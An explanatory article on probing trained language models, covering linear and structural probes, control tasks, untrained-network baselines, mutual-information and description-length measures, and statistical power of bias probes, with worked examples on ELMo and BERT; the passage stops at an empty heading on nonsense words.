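# Probing trained language models: supervised and unsupervised methods, and what it means for a model to be interpretable

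## What a probe is and what it can show

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network holds in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A researcher runs text through a trained network and records the activations, then trains a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to predict something about the text from the activations alone, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a sentence is true. If the probe's predictions are also accurate on text it was not trained on, the activations carry information about that property.

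In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the method in language processing to two groups who in 2015 trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Computer vision researchers proposed the same idea at about the same time. The researchers wanted to understand internal representations that were opaque. A language model's representations are produced by training rather than designed by people, so there is no documentation of what they encode.

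### From text to activations

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. The models discussed here are transformers, a network design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the text-generating kind in full. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, in a table, so at this point "bank" has the same vector in every sentence.

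Then come the layers, each with two parts. Attention mixes in information from the current and earlier positions, so that something about "river" can reach the position of "bank". A feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + feed-forward(l)

Here h(l) is the vector for one token after layer l. Each layer adds to this vector, which researchers call the residual stream, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) attributes the name to this addition. Its value at one token and one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

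The amount of data is already a problem. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and, at each layer, 4,096 numbers per token in the residual stream. That makes 131,072 numbers per token, and over 65 million for a 500-token page.

A single number in the stream rarely means anything to a person. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why with a thought experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If we multiply every vector by an invertible matrix and build the inverse of that matrix into the weights that come next, the new model gives the same output as the old one for every input, leaving aside details of normalisation. Yet every coordinate now holds a different number, so the architecture gives no reason to expect that coordinate 1,707 stands for something. Real models depart from this theory somewhat.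 In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) provisionally attribute this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, because it rescales each dimension separately.

The coordinates inside the feed-forward networks, called neurons, do have a special status, because a non-linear function acts on each one separately. But a single neuron still usually doesn't correspond to a single concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that might fire both for plural nouns and for comments in Python code.

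Elhage, Hume and their co-authors explain such mixtures by superposition, meaning that a model may represent more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. The team trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon, though they interfered with each other somewhat. The team said it was very unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

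Researchers therefore look for directions instead of single coordinates. A direction is a vector in activation space, and projecting an activation onto it gives one number, a weighted sum of all the activation's coordinates. That number can serve as a score for a concept even when no single coordinate can.

### The probe, formally

In Belinkov's setup, an original model f, trained on an original dataset, maps an input x to an output y. Its activations at layer l are f_l(x). The probe is a function g that predicts a property z, such as a word's part of speech, from f_l(x). To fit g, the researcher needs a probing dataset of inputs x labelled with their values of z, separate from the data that trained f. Fitting changes only the parameters of g and leaves f frozen. Otherwise the researcher would be teaching the model the property while trying to find out whether the model already had it.

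The tasks of f and g can be quite different. In Belinkov's example, f classifies the sentiment of a text and g predicts parts of speech from f's activations. The result of such an experiment depends on the probe and both datasets as well as the model.

The commonest probe is linear. For a property with two values it computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a vector of weights as long as h, b is a single number (the bias), and sigmoid(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) squeezes any score s into the range from 0 to 1. The result p is the probe's probability that the property is present. Take a toy activation with two coordinates, h = (2, −1), and a probe with w = (1, 0.5) and b = −0.5. The score is 2×1 + (−1)×0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73. The probe answers "yes", with moderate confidence.

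If the activation moves to (3, −3), both coordinates change a good deal, but the score is 3 − 1.5 − 0.5, which is 1 again. Changes at right angles to w never affect a linear probe's score, and in that sense the probe tests for only one direction. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a course text on interpretability methods, uses a more realistic activation of 768 numbers, which requires a probe with 768 weights and one bias. For a property with more than two values, each value gets its own weights and bias, and the probe predicts the value with the highest score.

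A probe can also have a hidden layer, which lets it detect patterns that no single direction captures. But this makes it harder to distinguish what was in the activations from what the probe computed.

### Where the labels come in

The probes described so far are supervised, meaning that people have labelled the probing dataset with the property and the probe is trained to match those labels. The result has a clear meaning to the extent that the labels do. Supervision also limits the search because, as Belinkov points out, the researcher has to name the property in advance, which in practice favours properties that somebody has already annotated, often in English, and those that somebody already thought relevant.

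Unsupervised methods look for structure in the activations without labels for the concept. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Clustering sorts the activations into groups. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. The resulting directions and groups have no names, so a person has to describe what each one represents, usually by reading the texts that score highest on it and looking for what they have in common. Ferrando and colleagues note that a language model can write these descriptions instead, which saves labour, but someone still has to judge whether they are right.

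The distinction between supervised and unsupervised methods is not always clear. Difference-in-means takes the average activation over one group of inputs, such as harmful requests, and subtracts the average over another, such as harmless requests. Ferrando and colleagues list it as unsupervised, but it is supervised by the definition above, because someone first has to label the inputs by sorting them into the two groups.

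### What a good score is

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe gets right. It is a simple measure, but it can easily mislead. If one statement in a hundred is a lie, a probe that always answers "not a lie" is 99% accurate.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", avoids this problem. It is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive example than to a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. The probe that always gives the same answer gets 0.5, which is chance, and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUROC can also be high when accuracy is low. Suppose a probe gives two true statements probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, and two false ones 0.20 and 0.10. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, it classifies all four as false, so its accuracy is 50%. Its AUROC is 1 because both true statements rank above both false ones,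 and a cutoff of 0.3 would classify all four correctly.

Neither number means much without something to compare it to. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. One needs a baseline, the score available without whatever the model is supposed to have learned. The crudest baseline always guesses the commonest label. A better one fits the same probe to simpler word vectors, or to the activations of a copy of the network with random weights. Random networks do surprisingly well, since their activations still depend on the input and a probe can exploit that. (Control tasks, which give the probe arbitrary labels to learn, check the further worry that it has merely memorised its training words.)

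Interpreting a probe's score also requires a ceiling, which Belinkov calls a skyline. This can be human performance, the best published system, or a model trained only to predict z from the text. A score of 87.8 is impressive if the baseline is 50 and the ceiling is 90, but it is almost no improvement if the baseline is 86.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Why should a weighted sum be able to find anything as abstract as sentiment? The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. In the version of Elhage and colleagues, an activation is a sum

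h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where each W is the direction of one feature and each x says how strongly that feature is present. The features may be complicated functions of the text; only the step from features to activation has to be linear. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where the vector for "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" lands close to "Paris". There are also reasons to expect it. A layer applies linear functions to its input, so it can pick up a linearly stored feature in one step. And Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, show in a simplified mathematical model that next-token training and gradient descent together favour linear representations.

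*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle that needs two dimensions. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that fails the test can be counted as one of the nonlinear ones. Lee and colleagues would replace both with claims about a specific feature, model, layer and dataset. Results can depend heavily on the dataset. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

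Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe's weights and a feature's direction are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If we double the first coordinate of every activation in the toy probe example, which is only a change of units, the activation (2, −1) becomes (4, −1). To keep the score at 1, we must halve the probe's first weight, to 0.5. But if the difference between plural and singular nouns was (1, 0) before, it is now (2, 0). So the best vector for reading a feature need not be the right one to add to change it.

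### Three claims

Suppose a linear probe predicts whether a noun is plural from the activation at that noun, with accuracy far above its baseline. At least three increasingly strong claims might follow.

The weakest claim a probe can support is that the information is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it. Lee and colleagues define this precisely for linear probes. A feature counts as linearly represented if some choice of weights and bias keeps the average error on the given dataset below a stated tolerance, so finding such a probe proves that the feature meets the definition.

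A stronger claim is that the model uses the information. If it does, then changing only "plural" to "singular" inside the activation should make the model continue "The keys" with "is" instead of "are". A probe alone cannot establish this claim, because the researcher fits g after f has finished training, and nothing in the fitting depends on what the later layers of f do with the activation. Bau Lab offers the example of a probe that recovers the number of vowels in a sentence with 95% accuracy, though the model probably has no use for vowel counts. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers intervene by editing the activation while the model runs and checking how the output changes. An edit may also change the output where a linear probe found nothing, because the model stores the information in a non-linear form.

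The strongest claim is that "plural" is a unit the model computes with, rather than a category imposed by the researcher's labels. Elhage and colleagues remark that "cat" and "car" look like two features, whereas "cat plus car" looks like a mixture. Yet a probe for "cat or car" could work very well, and adding its direction to an activation could well change what the model writes, even though "cat or car" would not be a unit the model computes with.

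The third claim is hard to test without a definition of a unit. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. They noted that "any function of the input" would include the mixtures, while "any property that people can understand" would exclude anything a model has discovered but people have not, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure that helps predict how proteins fold. They settled for a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admitted that this was slightly circular. Two years later, Ferrando and colleagues reported that the field still had no agreed definition.

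## Parts of speech: training a linear probe and checking it against controls

Part-of-speech tagging means labelling every word of a text as a noun, a verb, an adjective and so on. It makes a good first probing experiment because linguists have tagged large amounts of text by hand, and the right tag sometimes depends on the rest of the sentence. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love cheese". A probe that receives just the activation at "love" can tag both correctly only if the model has added information about the neighbouring words to that activation.

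Arne Köhn's 2015 paper, among the first of this kind, used word vectors that stay the same in every sentence, so he could not study the effect of context. In 2016 several groups, including Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, moved on to the layers inside networks. Alain and Bengio fitted linear classifiers to the intermediate layers of vision models and compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many points at once. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) instead compared a probe to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials. Much of the later dispute about probing concerns how to separate the probe's own ability to learn a task from the information in the activations.

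### The experiment, step by step

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a non-transformer language model from 2018. Its layer 0 gives each word a vector that depends only on the word's spelling. The two layers above it process the sentence word by word in both directions. Each vector has 1,024 numbers. The tagged text came from the Penn Treebank, a standard English corpus with 45 tags, such as NN for a singular noun.

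The first step is to run the sentences through the frozen model and save the vector for each word at each layer, together with the word's tag. The training part of the corpus has 39,832 sentences and gives about 950,000 such pairs. Another 1,700 sentences serve for development, meaning decisions such as when to stop training, and 2,416 for the final test. (A model that splits words into several tokens needs one more step, such as averaging the vectors of the pieces.)

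Then comes the probe itself:

p = softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A has one row of 1,024 weights for each of the 45 tags. Together with the biases in b, this gives the probe about 46,000 parameters, which training adjusts to raise the probability of the correct tag. The learning rate halves after each pass through the data that doesn't improve on the best result so far on the development sentences. Training stops after four such passes in a row.

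The researcher does this for each layer separately and compares the scores. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly from layer 1 and 96.6% from layer 2. Those scores are for the development sentences, which were also used to decide when to stop training. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) reran the experiment with a larger probe and scored it on the test sentences. They got 93.7% from layer 0, which represents each word without its context, 97.5% from layer 1 and 97.3% from layer 2. Context therefore adds almost four points.

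### Layers in BERT and later models

The best-known comparison of layers concerns BERT, a transformer from 2018. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, gave a single probe a weighted mix of all the layers:

mix = γ(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L h_L)

The weights s are positive and sum to 1, γ scales the weighted sum, and both are learned together with the probe. A high weight means the layer was useful to the probe for that task. The task's "centre of gravity" is the average layer number under these weights, so weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on layers 1, 2 and 3 give 2.1. As a second measure, the team added layers one at a time and recorded how much each improved the probe's score.

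*A Matter of Framing* (2020) summarizes the result as showing that the order of linguistic information in BERT's layers mirrors the traditional pipeline of language software. Nobody had built this order into BERT. In the traditional pipeline, one program tags parts of speech, the next works out the grammar, and later ones use both to identify who did what to whom and which words refer to the same person.

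Mixing weights can be misleading, since a layer may get a low weight only because another layer offers the same information. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) therefore trained a probe on each layer alone as well as on mixtures, in a Dutch and a multilingual version of BERT. The order may also differ in other models. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) applied Tenney's kind of probe to several relatives of BERT and found that they don't all hold linguistic knowledge in the same layers.

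Later work has moved away from looking for one right layer. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) probed every layer of BERT and of a small GPT-2 for words that mark gender, race, religion or age. When only some of the texts contained such words, the last layer was never the best, and layer 1 or 2 was best in five of eight cases. That makes sense for information that depends on single words, and it loosely fits the pipeline picture. *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, a March 2026 review by Rocchetti and Ferrara, reports Waldis and colleagues' evaluation of larger and more recent models. Probes did very well on parts of speech and less well on semantic roles and reasoning. But Waldis and colleagues probed only the final layer, so their result does not test the order that Tenney and colleagues found.

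### Control tasks

A probe may reach 97% accuracy because the activations encode part of speech. It could also reach that accuracy if the activations encode only which word is present, and the probe itself learned from 950,000 examples that "the" is an article and "cheese" a noun.

Hewitt and Liang's control task measures how good a probe is at this kind of memorising. They assign each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary) one of the 45 tags at random, with more frequent tags given a higher chance so that the mix of labels stays about the same as in the real task. Every occurrence of the word then gets that label, so if "love" is assigned "adverb", it is labelled an adverb in every sentence. Nothing in English predicts these labels, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. It can only guess the labels of words that did not occur in training.

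Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the scores of three probes on ELMo's layer 1:

| Probe | Real tags | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes differ by only a tenth of a point on real tags, but the one with the large hidden layer learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones. It has over a million weights, evidently enough to memorise a label for each word. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random labels right, so linear probes can memorise too. Shrinking the hidden layer greatly improved selectivity and barely reduced accuracy on real tags. Dropout, the usual remedy, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity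 and slightly reduced it for one probe.

The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The one with the hidden layer was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", where "rental" could be either. But it often tagged words like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, though the corpus labels them singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately in the activation and combined them itself, in which case the combination is evidence about the probe rather than about ELMo.

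Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A probe on ELMo's layer 1 is 0.6 points more accurate than one on layer 2, but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Layer 1 is closer to the input, so it may be easier for a probe to identify words there and map them to their usual tags. Its slightly higher accuracy therefore does not necessarily mean that layer 1 represents parts of speech better.

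Control tasks of this kind suit properties of words. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences, which have no word type to attach a random label to. The idea can still be adapted by first identifying the shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would recover a correct answer when patched into the model. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions in the reasoning, so a probe might learn only position. One control gives every state at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

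### Untrained networks as a baseline

Another way to check a probe is to keep the labels and replace the trained model with an untrained one. Zhang and Bowman showed in 2018 that a network with random weights gives nearly the same part-of-speech accuracy as a trained one. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison by putting an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's layer 0. A linear probe scored 96.3% on this network, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% on ELMo's trained layers 1 and 2. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.1% on the untrained network and 97.0% on ELMo's layer 2.

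The untrained network takes its word vectors from the trained model. Its random layers scramble each word's vector together with traces of the neighbouring words, but a probe trained on close to a million examples can learn to undo much of the scrambling.

Accuracy alone therefore gives no sign that training taught ELMo's second layer anything about parts of speech, but the layer's selectivity is 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained network. Words are harder to recognise from layer 2, so a probe that does equally well there must be using something else, which Hewitt and Liang argue ELMo acquired in training. When Zhang and Bowman gave the probe only a few training examples, it did much better on the trained network than on the untrained one.

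### The argument for the strongest probe

Everything so far suggests keeping probes weak. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite. If probing asks how much information an activation carries about a tag, they say, then the quantity to estimate is the mutual information between them:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

T is the tag and R is the activation. H(T), the entropy of the tag, is the average number of bits needed to state the tag without knowing anything about the word. H(T | R) is the average number still needed once the activation is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's cross-entropy gives an upper bound on it. The cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability the probe assigns to the right tag. It equals H(T | R) plus a penalty for the probe's errors, which is never negative.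 H(T) minus the cross-entropy is therefore a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the tag.

Suppose that nouns and verbs are the only tags and are equally common, so H(T) is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the right tag a probability of 0.9 has a cross-entropy of 0.15 bits, so the activation holds at least 0.85 bits of information about the tag. If a bigger probe reaches 0.99, the bound rises to 0.986. The activation is the same in both cases, and only the estimate has improved. On this view there is no reason to restrict the probe, and Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task is a false choice.

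Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks directly. A lookup table that returns each word's training label, and assigns the most common label to new words, solves the control task as well as anything can. Maximising selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves a lot of memorising. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags and so looked unselective, but the paper's other tests ranked it as the least able to learn a task on its own. Using the control task to measure selectivity assumes that success on random labels comes from the probe alone, but the probe also needs a representation from which it can recognise the words.

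Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the argument from information has an awkward consequence. A model computes its activations from the sentence alone, and processing can lose information but never create it, so BERT's activations cannot contain more information about a tag than the sentence does. They also contain no less, unless two sentences produce identical activations, which is very unlikely with vectors of real numbers. We therefore know before running the experiment that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. The same reasoning applies to an untrained network. A perfect probe would give every such model the same score, which would reflect a property of English rather than of the model.

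In practice probes are imperfect, as the team's measurements show. They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in eleven languages. For English the tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits unexplained and the best probe on fastText left 0.39, so context added 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the languages. In Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits. The true difference cannot be negative, so the probes must have had too little data to learn from. Parts of speech are also a rather easy target, because most words have only one likely tag.

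The theorem is sound, but mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. By this measure, a text in a fixed cipher carries as much information as the plain text. A probing result is interesting when a model has converted information implicit in the word order into a form that a simple function can extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this. They say the field should properly define what they call ease of extraction, but they leave that to others.

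### Description length

In Voita and Titov's definition, Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of words, but only Alice has the tags. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a tag to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so better predictions make the message shorter. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the message must also let him obtain it. The minimum description length is the length of the shortest message that gives Bob both the tags and the probe.

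Their online code pays for the probe without ever sending it. Alice sends the first few tags with no model at all. She and Bob then each train the same probe on those tags, from the same random start, and use it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode a larger block, and continue to the end. With K possible tags and blocks that end at t₁, t₂ and so on, the total is

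L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(tags in block i+1, given their activations)

where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples. In the actual experiments the first block was 0.1% of the data, and the blocks roughly doubled from there.

With 16 words and four possible tags, each tag takes 2 bits to encode without a model, and the whole message takes 32 bits. The table uses invented numbers to show the probability that the probe assigns to each correct label, both for real tags and for random ones.

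| Words sent | Probe trained on | Real tags: probability | Bits | Random labels: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | nothing | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 3–4 | words 1–2 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 5–8 | words 1–4 | 0.80 | 1.3 | 0.40 | 5.3 |
| 9–16 | words 1–8 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 2.6 |
| Total | | | 7.9 | | 15.9 |

Both probes might well reach the same accuracy after training on all 16 words. But the random labels took twice as many bits to encode, because the probe needed more examples before it could predict them. If a regularity is plain in the activations, the probe learns it from few examples, and the remaining labels take few bits to encode.

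The differences were larger on ELMo. For layer 1, the real tags took 96 kilobits and the random labels 515. At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real tags (93.7%), since a random label depends only on the word while a real tag can depend on context. Selectivity would therefore be negative. Yet the code for the random labels was about 75% longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

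They also used a variational code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly and uses fewer bits for those that need little precision. Training with this code prunes units whose weights take more bits to send than they save in encoding the labels. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, the layer-1 probe for real tags shrank to 55 and 35 units, and the one for random labels to 272 and 260. Training thus finds a suitably small probe, which Hewitt and Liang had to search for by hand.

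Description length also distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones. In a second set of part-of-speech data, accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo's layer 1 and 95.7% for a version with random weights above layer 0. The online code was 192 kilobits for the trained network, 294 for the random one, and 462 for layer 0 alone. The difference was less clear for coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. There, the variational code was slightly longer for ELMo's layer 2 than for the random network (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), although the online code was shorter.

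Probes of this kind are still in use, for instance in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Description length still depends on the type of probe and on the dataset, and it can disagree with selectivity. When ELMo's layers are compared on parts of speech, description length favours layer 1 (96 kilobits, against 115 for layer 2), while selectivity favours layer 2. Description length is short when tags are easy to learn from a layer by any method, including recognising the word and recalling its usual tag. Selectivity penalises a layer that makes it easy to learn tags by recognising words. Neither measure shows whether ELMo itself uses the tags.

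### When a probe fails

Early papers often took low accuracy to mean that the property was absent from the activations. Belinkov quotes several that say so, though some add that it might be present in a form the model could not use. Pimentel's theorem makes the unqualified claim hard to defend, because anything one can work out from the sentence one can in principle work out from the activations. A failed linear probe can at most show that no direction in that layer separates the classes well. Even that conclusion requires enough data, and Hai and Li have worked out how much.

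They study social bias, specifically whether a probe can detect demographic words in a text from the model's activations. They imagine an auditor whose probe separates "He is a doctor" from "She is a doctor" perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The same probe on the same model gets 0.70 on a realistic corpus, where seven in ten sentences don't mention gender, and 0.55 on a sample of a hundred sentences with even fewer gendered words.

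The drop follows from the pairs of positive and negative examples that AUROC compares. Let α be the share of texts that contain a marker word, and suppose the probe recognises markers perfectly. If at least one text of the pair has a marker, the probe ranks the pair correctly. If neither has one, it can only guess. With α = 0.3, neither has a marker in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs, so the best possible AUROC is 0.51 + 0.245 = 0.755. For markers that the probe recognises less than perfectly, Hai and Li's formula is

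AUROC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1−α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1−α)²/2

where s is the distance between the two classes of marked activations, relative to their spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They tested it on six models and four kinds of marker. With markers in every text, all 24 combinations gave an AUROC of 1.000. With markers in 30% of 300 texts, the results ranged from 0.67 to 0.73, a little under the limit because real probes have to learn from limited data.

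The formula shows how many texts an auditor needs before a null result is informative. If there is no signal, the AUROC measured on 100 held-out texts, half from each class, varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.058. The auditor's 0.55 is within one standard deviation of chance, so she can conclude almost nothing from it. For an 80% chance of detecting a real signal, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, Hai and Li's formulas require about 230 held-out texts if a tenth of them contain perfectly recognisable markers, and about 5,300 if one in fifty do. These are minimums for an ideal probe, and they roughly double if she pools scores from cross-validation, in which every text is used once for testing. Hai and Li say that a null result from fewer texts should be reported as "underpowered", not "unbiased".

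A failed probe is thus evidence only against signals above a stated size. An auditor who tests 5,300 texts and gets 0.50 has good grounds to say that the layer contains no such signal in linear form, at least if the same procedure finds a signal she has planted. Switching to a nonlinear probe is a poor substitute for more data. In Hai and Li's tests on 300 texts, probes with a hidden layer did slightly worse than linear ones, by a median of 0.015.

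The calculation also assumes that texts without a marker carry no information about the label, but Hai and Li found that this can be false for ordinary text. They took sentences about professions that mentioned no gender and labelled each by whether men or women dominate the profession. Linear probes separated the two groups perfectly in all six models. An auditor who counted only explicit words like "he" and "she" would have classed none of these sentences as informative.

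## Grammar trees: a probe that measures distances

A part-of-speech probe reads one activation and returns one label. Much of grammar concerns relations between words, which a label on a single word can't express. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on the method described below, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but it means that the chef was out of food.

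Linguists draw these relations as a dependency tree. Every word except the root attaches to another word, called its head. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. "Chef" and "was" are 1 link apart, while "store" and "was" are 4 links apart even though they are next to each other in the sentence. The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, except for the direction of the links, because the pairs at distance 1 are the links.

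In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) used this fact to look for a whole tree at once. They asked whether one linear transformation of a model's activations could, for every sentence, make the distances between word vectors match the distances between those words in the tree.

### From activations to a tree

For words i and j with activations h_i and h_j, the structural probe computes

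d(i, j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

B is a matrix with k rows and one column for each number in the activation. The formula subtracts one activation from the other, multiplies the difference by B to get k numbers, and adds up their squares. Training adjusts B, the probe's only parameter, to minimise

Σ over sentences (1/n²) Σ over i, j |tree distance(i, j) − d(i, j)²|

where n is the number of words in the sentence. A sentence has n² ordered pairs of words, so dividing by n² stops long sentences from dominating.

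Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones, probably for a geometric reason. Suppose each link in the tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two words three links apart is then 3, so squared distances can reproduce any tree exactly. Plain distances fail when three words share a head, because the words would have to be 1 away from the head and 2 away from each other, and no arrangement of points satisfies that.

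Take the sentence "Old dogs rarely bark". "Old" hangs from "dogs", and both "dogs" and "rarely" hang from "bark". Suppose that a toy model gives these activations:

- Old: (0, 1, 3)
- dogs: (0, 0, 0)
- rarely: (1, −1, 3)
- bark: (1, 0, 0)

The third number might record that a word is a modifier, which doesn't help here. Let B have the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so it keeps the first two numbers and drops the third. For "Old" and "rarely", the difference is (−1, 2, 0), B reduces it to (−1, 2), and the squared distance is 1 + 4 = 5.

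| Pair | Tree distance | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old – dogs | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| dogs – bark | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| rarely – bark | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Old – bark | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| dogs – rarely | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Old – rarely | 3 | 5 | 5 |

After applying B, only the last pair is wrong, by 2. The loss counts that pair in both orders and divides the total by 16, which gives 0.25. An exact fit would need three dimensions, one for each link.

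To turn distances into a tree, we take the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. We can find it by linking the closest pair first, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. Here the three pairs at distance 1 connect all four words and give the correct tree, despite the error on the last pair. The same procedure on the untransformed activations would link "Old" to "rarely".

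The links in the resulting tree have no direction. To find the direction, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix, B, so that the squared length of Bh matches a word's depth (its distance from the root). The deeper word of a linked pair is then the dependent.

### Results on ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning tested the probe on the Penn Treebank. Their main score, the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), is the percentage of links in the true tree that also appear in the predicted tree. They also measured the rank correlation between true and predicted distances.

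| Source of the distances | UUAS | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo layer 0, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| Layer 0 averaged over nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| Untrained recurrent network on layer 0 | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

An untrained network came within a point of ELMo on parts of speech, but on grammar trees it fell 17 points short of ELMo's layer 1. The tree result is therefore much better evidence that the activations contain something learned in training. The depth probe correctly identified the root of the sentence 90.1% of the time using activations from layer 16 of BERT-large.

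The probe also needed few dimensions to recover the trees. BERT-large's activations have 1,024 dimensions, but accuracy stopped improving once B had 64 or 128 rows. In principle, 64 dimensions are enough to match every distance in a 65-word sentence's tree exactly.

A linear transformation can recover more than a UUAS of 82.5 reflects. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with an equally small parser trained to predict links rather than distances. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, but did worse on distance correlation. Hewitt and Manning had expected stronger parsers to be more accurate, but they were testing a stricter claim, that the tree distance between every pair of words is a property of the vector space.

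### Nonsense words

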